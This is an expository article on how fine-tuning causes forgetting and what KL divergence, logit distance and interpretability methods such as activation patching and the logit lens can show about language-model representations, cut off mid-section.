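A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with many settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and produced a model with a lower KL from the base model. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

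To study more cases, the team built a small network that labels handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for any other. Forgetting meant losing accuracy on the clothing. The team compared how much of the variance in forgetting different measures explained:

| Measure of change in the small network | Variance explained |
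|---|---|
| KL, original as weight | 96% |
| KL, fine-tuned version as weight | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 34 to 58% |
| Change in the activations, two measures | 52 to 55% |

Total variation predicted forgetting less well than KL here, although it predicted flip rates better in compressed models. The low values for activations mean that the distance they moved predicted forgetting poorly, but internal states can also be compared in other ways.

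In this small setting, the team could calculate which always-correct labels would keep KL lowest. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence for KL's role than a correlation, because the team changed the target distribution and forgetting changed as predicted. It doesn't prove that KL is the cause, since different labels also lead to different weights and activations. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage old skills.

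They do explain why reinforcement learning keeps KL low. Let p be the model's current distribution over answers, and let p(correct) be the total probability it gives to correct ones. Among all distributions q that give only correct answers, the closest to p keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions, and its divergence is

KL(q‖p) = −log p(correct)

For example, suppose the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The closest distribution with only even digits gives each of them 0.20, and its KL from the original is 0.22 nats. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" would push the network towards a distribution with a KL of 1.83 nats, although both solutions are always correct. Reinforcement learning favours the closer solution because it reweights answers that the model itself produces. The proof uses the KL with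 the fine-tuned version first. The best predictor of forgetting put the original first, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the small network.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from training made little difference in most cases, and they attribute the advantage to training on data that the model generates as it learns. One of their results is hard to explain with a simple account based on KL. When they fine-tuned models on the starting model's own correct answers, which by the formula above should be the closest available target, the models still forgot much more than those trained with reinforcement learning to a similar gain. This result may still be compatible with an account based on KL, because training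 for several passes over a limited set of answers can push a model past the distribution they came from. In that case, the KL of the training target is not a reliable guide to the KL of the finished model.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct exception, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar science task. Their reinforcement-learning version had a higher KL from the base model than their supervised version, but it forgot less and kept more of the attention heads that the base model had relied on for the task. This shows that a version with the higher KL can keep more of its old skills and computation. It is not a failed replication, however, because they measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from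 the supervised version, not from the base model.

A guarantee about old skills requires measurements on the old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves one from the average KL per token on an old task:

change in average score ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. The formula combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule for whole texts. For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 nats per token limits the change to 0.07, but a KL of 0.01 nats per token allows a change of up to 0.71. A low KL on the new task gives this kind of limit only if the new task's data are similar enough to the old task's.

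## What output distributions can prove about representations

The Qwen team's output comparisons could not show whether reinforcement learning had strengthened an existing preference or built a new way of choosing. But outputs limit how the last hidden state can have changed, because a single matrix turns that vector into logits. If the top token changed, we can calculate at least how far the hidden state must have moved. We can also ask how similar the hidden states of two versions must be when their outputs are similar.

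### The smallest displacement behind a flip

The logit gap between the top token a and another token b is h · (uₐ − u_b), where h is the last hidden state after normalisation and the u's are the tokens' columns in the unembedding. Suppose the unembedding stays the same and the hidden state moves from h to h + d. Token b catches up with a if the movement closes the gap:

d · (u_b − uₐ) ≥ zₐ − z_b

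The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

‖d‖ ≥ (zₐ − z_b) / ‖uₐ − u_b‖

The smallest displacement that can change the top token is the lowest value of the right-hand side over all tokens b. Moving the hidden state exactly that far in the direction of u_b − uₐ produces a tie. (Normalisation keeps the hidden state from reaching every point, so the true minimum can be slightly larger.)

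A third token can be easier to promote than the runner-up. If the runner-up's logit is 0.5 below the leader's and their columns are 1 apart, overtaking the leader takes a displacement of 0.5. If the third token's logit is 0.8 below the leader's but their columns are 2 apart, it takes a displacement of only 0.4.

If we know the probabilities before and after, we can replace the gap in the formula with the change in the gap. Suppose the columns for A and B are 1 apart. The minimum displacement is then 0.05 for the swapped near-tie, 2.57 for the cut lead and 5.78 for the reversed lead. The minimum for the cut lead is about 50 times that for the swapped near-tie, even though the cut lead leaves the top token unchanged.

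These minimums apply when the hidden state moves in the most effective direction. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a displacement in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given line, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. An undirected disturbance such as rounding error therefore usually has to be much larger than the minimum to flip the top token. A flip proves only that the hidden state moved along one line, possibly by very little. It provides no information about movement in the other 4,095 directions and doesn't show whether the hidden state still encodes the same things.

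Between two versions, even that small conclusion can fail, because training may have changed the unembedding. If h′ is the new hidden state and Δu is the change in a token's column, the change in the logit gap has two parts:

g′ − g = (h′ − h) · (uₐ − u_b) + h′ · (Δuₐ − Δu_b)

A change in the unembedding can flip the top token even if the hidden state stays the same. For example, swapping the unembedding columns for "yes" and "no" would reverse every choice between them without altering any last hidden state. Someone who has both sets of weights can separate the effects of the unembedding and the hidden state by multiplying the new hidden state by the old unembedding. If this restores the old top token, the change in the unembedding was necessary for the flip.

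### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how much displacement a prediction can tolerate, which they call the Token Constraint Bound. It covers the whole distribution instead of one pair of tokens:

δ = ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖uᵢ − ū‖²)

Here ū is the average of all the columns, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the probabilities. If the hidden state moves by less than δ, the vector of probabilities moves by at most ε in straight-line distance. This holds only to a first approximation, because the formula treats the probabilities as changing linearly with the hidden state. δ is small when several tokens with high probabilities have columns far from the average, since a small movement then shifts a lot of probability between them.

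The bound is easy to mistake for the distance to a flip. With only two tokens whose columns are at a distance of 1, both quantities have simple formulas. The distance to a flip is the logit gap, and the bound is ε / (√2 p₁p₂). Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, which gives these values:

| Probabilities | Smallest displacement that flips the top token | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 2.8 |
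| 0.90, 0.10 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 4.6 | 71 |

When the top two tokens are exactly tied, any movement in the right direction changes the top token, yet the bound is 2.8. As the logit gap grows, the bound grows exponentially, while the distance needed to change the top token grows only in proportion to the gap. An ε of 1 is also a very large tolerance, since two probability vectors can never be more than √2 apart. Liu and colleagues use the bound only to compare predictions with each other, and the choice of ε doesn't affect those comparisons.

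Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the same mismatch. The bound's correlation with the logit gap was 0.62 on 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, but −0.40 on 309 more varied prompts. On the varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σpᵢ², which is roughly the number of tokens that share the probability. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of about 0.001, a small displacement barely changes any single probability, so the bound is high. But the leading tokens are nearly tied, so almost any displacement will change which one is on top.

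A wrong answer can also have a high bound. On one school-level maths problem, the model answered correctly with a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question raised the bound to 47 and made the answer wrong. A version of the prompt without worked examples also gave a wrong answer, with a bound of 49,450. The logit gap was 3.25 for the correct answer and only 11.29 for this last one.

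Liu and colleagues also revised prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound. On a set of ambiguous exam questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and the worst accuracy under small changes to the prompt rose from 15% to 30%. These figures come from a table that they describe as illustrative, and two of its averages can't describe the same predictions. For the original prompts, it lists an average logit gap of 1.5 and an average effective vocabulary of 1.01, but a gap of 1.5 implies an effective vocabulary of at least 1.4.

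Anyone who can calculate the bound already has the logits and the unembedding, so they can calculate the distance to a flip directly. That distance is a better measure of how fragile a top token is. The bound is more useful for judging how much the probabilities as a whole would change under a small disturbance.

### Identical outputs on every input

Even if two models give identical probabilities on every possible input, their hidden states can differ, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of a rotated residual stream. A theorem from earlier work, including that of Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), limits how the last hidden states of such models can differ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, builds on that theorem.

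The theorem applies to two models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, M, in the last hidden state. It also needs a diversity condition: the hidden states must vary in all M directions across inputs, and the columns of the unembedding must vary in all M directions across tokens. If the two models then give the same probabilities on every input x, there is an invertible matrix A such that

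h(x) = A h′(x) for every x

In other words, the last hidden states are the same apart from a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation or a stretch.

The proof starts from the logit gaps, which must be identical if the probabilities are. Choose a reference token and M other tokens, and let L be the matrix whose rows are the differences between their columns and the reference token's column. With L′ for the same matrix in the second model, the equal gaps become

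L h(x) = L′ h′(x)

The diversity condition lets us choose tokens for which L is invertible, so h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x). The matrix A = L⁻¹L′ does not depend on the input, and the diversity of the hidden states guarantees that it is also invertible.

Without the diversity condition, there could be a direction in which no two columns differ. Moving a hidden state in that direction would not change the probabilities, so the hidden states could differ there in any way. Large vocabularies make this unlikely. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, many times the number of dimensions in its hidden state.

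A linear change of coordinates preserves everything that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, can detect. If a probe with weights w detects on the first model that "it" refers to the chicken, a probe with weights Aᵀw gives the same sum on the second. But distances and angles between hidden states can change, so two inputs that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other.

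If the two versions also share an unembedding, then L = L′ and A is the identity, so their last hidden states must be identical. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model but freezes its unembedding, any change to the last hidden state at a position changes at least one probability there, though the change in probability may be too small to notice.

The theorem does not restrict how a model computes its last hidden state, so the two models can have different architectures and numbers of layers. But agreement on a finite set of texts does not satisfy the theorem's main condition, and no one can test every possible text.

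### Nearly identical outputs with different representations

The theorem requires two models to give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models never do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are nearly equivalent. They construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence for which no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's.

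Four tokens and two dimensions are enough to illustrate the argument. Each token's column points in one of four directions and has length ρ. Each hidden state has length 1 and points the same way as the column of the token that should come next.

| Token | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | right | right |
| "car" | up | up |
| "bus" | left | down |
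| "dog" | down | left |

The second model has exchanged the places of "bus" and "dog", and the hidden states for those tokens have moved along with the columns. Both models therefore have the same top token on every input. When the next token should be "cat", the first model's logits for "cat", "car", "bus" and "dog" are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0. The second model's are ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ. They disagree about whether "bus" or "dog" is less likely, but both probabilities shrink as the columns get longer:

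| Column length ρ | Probability of the top token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.0011 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 |

Lengthening the columns has the same effect as lowering the temperature and leaves all the hidden states unchanged. The log-ratios for "bus" and "dog" grow in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities that weight them in the KL fall exponentially, so the products go to zero.

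No linear map connects the two models' arrangements. A linear map in two dimensions that keeps "right" and "up" in place must keep every other direction in place too, so it can't turn "left" into "down". In the first model, a diagonal line separates the animals, at the right and the bottom, from the vehicles, at the top and the left. In the second model, the animals are at the right and the left and the vehicles are at the top and the bottom, so no straight line separates them. The representation has changed in the sense that matters here, because a linear probe can distinguish animals from vehicles in the first model but not in the second, even though the top tokens are all the same and the KL divergence can be 0.00007 nats.

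Nielsen and colleagues measure similarity with mean canonical correlation. This method finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the hidden states are most strongly correlated, and averages those correlations. The result is 1 if a linear map connects the two sets of hidden states. In the four-token example it is 0.5, because the diagonal that separates "cat" and "car" from "bus" and "dog" does so in both models, while the other diagonal has no counterpart. Nielsen and colleagues' simulated pairs were even less similar. As they increased the length of the columns from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

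This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. The rearrangement stays hidden only if both models are almost certain about every input. In the example, when the top token has a probability of 0.907, the KL divergence is 0.129 nats, slightly more than Felicio's median for rounding weights to 4 bits. Language models often spread their probability over several tokens, and a rearrangement that altered the balance among those tokens would show up in the KL divergence. A rearrangement among tokens that are hardly ever plausible in the same place could go unnoticed.

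The construction also needs a different unembedding. If "dog" kept its old column, a hidden state that had moved to the left would no longer make "dog" the top token. Freezing the unembedding during fine-tuning therefore rules out this kind of exchange, though hidden states could still move within the region where the top token stays the same.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for a similar rearrangement in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The classifiers' last-layer hidden states had only two dimensions. Images of trucks clustered between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

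The KL divergence between these two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, which is far from zero. The experiment shows that models can perform equally well with different representations, but not that trained models with nearly identical outputs have different representations. It also used only ten clusters in two dimensions, so each cluster had few possible neighbours, whereas a language model's representations have thousands of dimensions. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar representations. This suggests that such rearrangements may be less common in larger models, although the widest network tested had only 256 units per layer.

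### Logit distance

A measure that counts unlikely tokens as fully as likely ones would detect the exchange of "bus" and "dog". Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study such a measure. They first subtract the average logit from every logit, so that a constant added to all of them has no effect. The squared logit distance is then the sum of squared differences over the vocabulary, averaged over inputs:

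D² = average over x of Σᵢ (zᵢ(x) − z′ᵢ(x))²

In the four-token example, the logits of two tokens differ by ρ, so D is ρ√2. As ρ goes from 3 to 12, D rises from 4.2 to 17, while the KL divergence falls to almost zero.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (M v)

where M is again the number of dimensions. To find v, one takes the M independent directions in which the first model's logits vary across inputs and picks the one with the least variance. If M is 100, v is 0.5 and D² is 5, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.9. If the logits hardly vary in one of the directions, v is close to zero and the guarantee is weak even for a small D. In the four-token example the formula gives a minimum of zero at every column length, so it correctly promises nothing.

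The 2026 paper also bounds the error of linear probes. If a linear probe can recover the probabilities of some concept from the first model's hidden states, then the best linear probe on the second model has a KL divergence error of at most a constant times D². The constant depends on the concept and on the first model's unembedding.

However, a large logit distance does not show that the hidden states are dissimilar. Doubling every column of the unembedding doubles every logit and can make D very large, but it leaves the hidden states unchanged, so their mean canonical correlation is 1. The measure also needs the logits of all tokens, but often only those of the most likely tokens are saved. It gives full weight even to tokens that neither model would ever produce, whose logits may be little more than noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this as a trade-off, since a student model trained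 to match those logits may learn the noise too.

Most published comparisons report KL divergence, so it would help to have a way of converting KL into logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove one, on the assumption that both models always give every token a probability of at least τ:

2 KL ≤ D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The left-hand side means that a small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence. The right-hand side gives the reverse implication, but its factor is very large for language models. With 50,000 tokens, the floor τ can't be higher than 1/50,000, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. At that maximum, which a model reaches only by giving every token the same probability on every input, the factor is about 23 million.

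A floor of one in a billion raises the factor to about 1.7 trillion. At a KL of 0.0009 nats, Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding, the formula would allow a D² of up to 1.5 billion. But the floor alone limits D² to about 90 million, so measuring the KL adds no information about D². A better proof would not help much, because Nielsen and colleagues also show that the factor must grow roughly in proportion to 1/τ. The same is true for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

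### Students that match a teacher's outputs

Distillation offers a practical test because it trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. Training usually minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to minimise squared or absolute differences in logits. They trained five teachers for each dataset and five students of each kind for each teacher.

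The first dataset contains artificial two-dimensional points with seven labels. The second, CIFAR-100, contains photographs in 100 categories. The third, SUB, contains generated images of birds from 33 classes, each with an annotated attribute such as crest colour. The SUB teachers learned both the classes and the attributes, so a linear probe could read either from their last hidden state. The students learned only from the teachers' class probabilities.

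| Dataset | Student's training loss | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Probe accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 | not applicable |
| Artificial points | squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.999 | not applicable |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 | not applicable |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit difference | 49.3% | 0.76 | not applicable |
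| SUB | KL | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | squared logit difference | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |
| SUB | absolute logit difference | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |

In the most striking result, on SUB, students trained with KL classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, which scored 91%. But linear probes identified the attributes from the students' representations with only 6% accuracy, compared with 92% for the teachers and about 3% for random guessing. A user who saw only the top class could not have told that the students had lost this information, or at least no longer encoded it in a form that a linear probe can read.

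The logits carried the missing information even though they scored classes, not attributes. Two images of the same kind of bird with different crests can have the same top class but slightly different logits for the 32 other classes. Matching all those logits requires the student to keep the distinction, whereas KL penalizes mismatches only slightly for classes with almost no probability.

The experiment does not fully isolate that explanation. On the artificial points and on SUB, the students trained on logits had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained on KL. They matched the teacher better by both measures, so some of their advantage may have come from easier training. A cleaner test would compare students with the same KL divergence but different logit distances.

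None of the students was a language model, and Nielsen and colleagues leave the distillation of large language models to future work. The assumption that there are more tokens than dimensions does, however, fit language models better than it fits many image classifiers. Their students also started without the teacher's weights. A fine-tuned or compressed copy starts with the original's hidden states and unembedding, which training or rounding then changes. The copy's representations may well stay similar for that reason, but a low KL divergence does not prove that they do.

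### What the proofs leave out

All of these guarantees concern linear similarity at the last layer. Two sets of hidden states may still be alike in other ways when no linear map connects them. For example, each input may have the same nearest neighbours in both sets. Huh and colleagues (2024), cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found more agreement between separately trained models when comparing neighbours than when using linear measures. If a small KL divergence does guarantee some kind of similarity, it may be one of these looser kinds.

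There is no comparable theorem for earlier layers. The proof for the last layer works because the logits are a linear function of its hidden state. Between every earlier layer and the logits are further attention and feed-forward parts, which can ignore some differences in their input and amplify others. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the proof to intermediate layers as an open problem, so two versions with identical probabilities on every input could still encode different things in their middle layers.

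## Changing the internal state and measuring the output

No theorem connects the middle layers to the output, but researchers can test the connection by intervening. The usual technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

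1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one feed-forward part, with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position gives a map of where the model handles that information. The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English, so it doesn't show where the model handles the language. A researcher could find that by patching from an Italian version instead. Both runs use the same weights; the next section covers patching between two versions of a model.

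### Four ways to score a patch

The researcher then has to choose how to measure the patch's effect. Options include the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the probability of "Paris", the KL divergence from the ordinary Louvre run, and whether "Paris" is now the top token. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same patch.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. This follows from softmax. Adding 2 to one logit multiplies that token's odds by e², or about 7.4, whatever the odds were before:

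p′ / (1 − p′) = e² × p / (1 − p)

A probability of 0.16% rises to 1.2%, but one of 13.5% rises to 54%. The effect is small again near 100%, where 98.8% rises to 99.8%.

Suppose that five attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of "Paris", that only "Paris" and "Rome" have any real probability, and that a researcher patches in the heads one after another:

| Heads patched | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Gain in points | Top token |
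|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.4 | 0.2% | | "Rome" |
| 1 | −4.4 | 1.2% | 1 | "Rome" |
| 2 | −2.4 | 8.3% | 7 | "Rome" |
| 3 | −0.4 | 40.1% | 32 | "Rome" |
| 4 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 43 | "Paris" |
| 5 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 14 | "Paris" |

All five heads have the same effect, but a researcher watching only the top token would attribute the whole change to the fourth. Patching the heads in a different order would make another head appear responsible. If the researcher patched each head on its own, the top token would never change, and none of the heads would appear to matter.

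Heimersheim and Nanda advise against discrete measures such as the top token when a researcher is still looking for the relevant parts of the model. They trust the logit difference most because the residual stream is a sum, so each part adds its own amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of normalisation. In their example from GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

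They do find discrete measures useful when a researcher already has a hypothesis and patches many parts at once to confirm it. The researcher then wants to know whether these parts are enough for the model to get the answer right, which accuracy measures.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch merely breaks the model. Suppose a patch makes the model give all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same logit. In the example, the logit difference would rise from −6.4 to 0, a larger increase than three of the heads produce together, although the patch contributed nothing about Paris. KL divergence would reveal the damage. If the ordinary Louvre run gives "Paris" 97.3% and "Rome" the rest, the divergence from that run would rise from about 6 nats to nearly 11. But KL divergence also picks up changes in unrelated tokens, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing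 several measures and checking whether they agree.

The direction of copying also affects what a flip means. Copying an activation from the run with the right answer into the other run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. In the second test, an unchanged top token is weak evidence that a part was not involved, because some models have backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% loss is visible in the logit difference but may well be too small to change the top token.

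### A finding that depends on the measure

The choice of measure has affected conclusions about real models. Meng and colleagues (2022) had proposed that models recall facts mainly in the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject, then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward parts at a time. To compare positions, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

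| How the subject was corrupted | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token has the largest effect in both probabilities and logits, but its lead falls from more than four times in probabilities to about a fifth in logits. When noise is used instead, switching from probabilities to logits reverses the order. A likely reason is that the curve that turns logits into probabilities is steepest in the middle, so probabilities exaggerate the effect of any patch large enough to reach that part.

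The reversal appears only with noise, which Zhang and Nanda consider the less reliable method because it puts the model in states that did not occur in training. They saw signs of this when GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that probability made factual recall look far more concentrated at one position than the logit difference did.

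Measuring probability can also miss parts of the model that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of "Mary". In one experiment, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the average probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads and count as a detection. Both heads were detected using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

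### Thresholds that continuous measures also show

So far the sharp changes have come from the measure. But a model could contain real thresholds, where a slight change in a hidden state makes the later layers respond very differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for them by blending the hidden states of two prompts. They took the states after the first layer at the last position, h_A and h_B, and replaced the first with a mixture:

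h(α) = h_A + α(h_B − h_A)

The state at α = 0 is the first prompt's, and the state at α = 1 is the second's. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the last hidden state had moved from its position at α = 0.

If the later layers passed on the mixture in proportion, the top token would still flip. Suppose the logit difference between two tokens fell steadily from 3 to −3 over 49 steps. Each step would lower it by about 0.12 and change either token's probability by at most 3 percentage points, but the top token would change abruptly in the middle. If the model itself had a threshold, the last hidden state would hardly move for most of the steps and then move a lot within a few.

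Janiak and colleagues first tried six pairs of prompts on Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differed only in their last word. In three pairs, that word changed what should come next:

- "The house at the end of the street was very" (top token "quiet") and the same sentence ending in "in" (top token "a")
- "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he was" ("late") and the same ending in "had" ("been")
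- "And then she picked up the phone to call her" ("mom") and the same ending in "him" (a full stop)

In the other three, the last words were close in meaning or use, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The output moved almost in proportion to α for these similar pairs, but for the dissimilar pairs it stayed nearly flat, jumped, and stayed nearly flat again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top tokens showed the same pattern. The jump appears in two continuous measures that do not depend on the top token or softmax, so it is not an artefact of either.

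Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. They also tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models. It was nearly straight in untrained models and grew steeper during training, though OLMo-1B's curve stopped changing earlier than OLMo-7B's. These passage pairs are less natural than the first six. Only the last position receives the mixture, so at α = 1 the model combines the second passage's final state with the first passage's earlier words, a combination no ordinary text would produce.

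Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. When they blended the states after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs of prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions even between similar prompts, but the smaller difference also weakens the idea that each region corresponds to one meaning.

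The researchers had changed the early hidden state smoothly, and the later layers turned this into a sudden change in the output. An abrupt change in the output, even one confirmed by the logit difference, is therefore not evidence that its cause was abrupt. Many small internal switches can also flip without any visible break in the prediction. Between the two ends of a typical blend in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the gates in the last layer's feed-forward part changed sign, yet the output jumped only once.

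### Top tokens that change between layers

During a single ordinary run, the logit lens gives a top token for every layer, and this token often changes from layer to layer. Once no later layer changes it, researchers say that it has saturated. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the second-ranked token, the third, and so on. In one of its examples from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the top token settles on "toy" at layer 44, the second on "ball" at layer 45, and the third on "ribbon" at layer 46.

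They examined 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the ranks tend to settle in this order. They limited the analysis to positions where the top token had saturated within the first 85% of the layers, since later cases leave too few layers to study. They suggest that the model works through separate tasks in sequence, first choosing the top token and then switching to the second. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state which rank the model was settling, and it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also report that copying a hidden state from a position where the top token had already saturated into another position could make the top token there saturate at that layer.

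Results from an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights complicate this account. Its top four tokens also tended to settle in order, though less consistently, and the classifier reached 86.1%, compared with 33.3% by chance. An untrained model has not learned to choose a best token and then a second-best, and Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself produces the order. The order could also have a simpler cause. The highest logits in a large set tend to be further apart than those below them, and the second token can swap places with the first or the third, whereas the first can swap only with the second. Small updates in the late layers would then keep changing the lower ranks after the top token had settled, without any switch between tasks.

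The lens itself may also produce some of the changes. Earlier layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so a middle layer could already encode "Paris" along directions that the unembedding decodes as another token. The top token would then seem to change when a later layer only rearranged the information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses this problem by training a separate linear translation for each layer, so that the translated state predicts the model's final output as well as possible. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network, but the tuned lens did not. The logit lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and on a small OPT model. A flip that appears with the logit lens but not with the tuned lens is probably a decoding error.

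The tuned lens can err in the other direction. Because it is trained to predict the final output, it may pick up information that the model has not yet used, or never uses. Interventions avoid both problems because they test what the remaining layers respond to. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters all 144 calendar questions of the form "Four months from March is". In one set of tests, they shifted the hidden state at the word "March" towards that of another month. In the other, they shifted the hidden state at the last position towards that of prompts with a different answer. Changing the input month had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the answer had most of its effect in roughly the last third.

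This provides better evidence than a lens does that processing changes with depth. Haim and McNamee measured the change with a difference in logits, not with the top token. But some of the change may reflect only where the information is. Once attention has copied "March" from its own position to the last one, changing the internal state at the original position can no longer affect the answer, even if the model keeps processing the month in the same way.

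### When one token decides the answer

A change of token can also result from the course of a whole response. Bigelow and colleagues (2025) developed Forking Paths Analysis to find the tokens that determine a model's final answer. At each position in a response, the researcher substitutes each of the most likely next tokens, lets the model finish the response many times, and records the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probabilities of the substituted tokens gives an outcome distribution for that position. In responses from GPT-3.5, this distribution sometimes changed suddenly at a single "forking token".

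Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether the hidden states change at the same points. They steered a small model, Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, by adding a vector to its hidden states to push it towards a chosen answer. The vector was the average of the hidden states from 500 responses that ended in that answer, minus the average from 500 responses that did not. They started steering at different positions, generated ten continuations from each, and measured how much more often the model gave the chosen answer than without steering.

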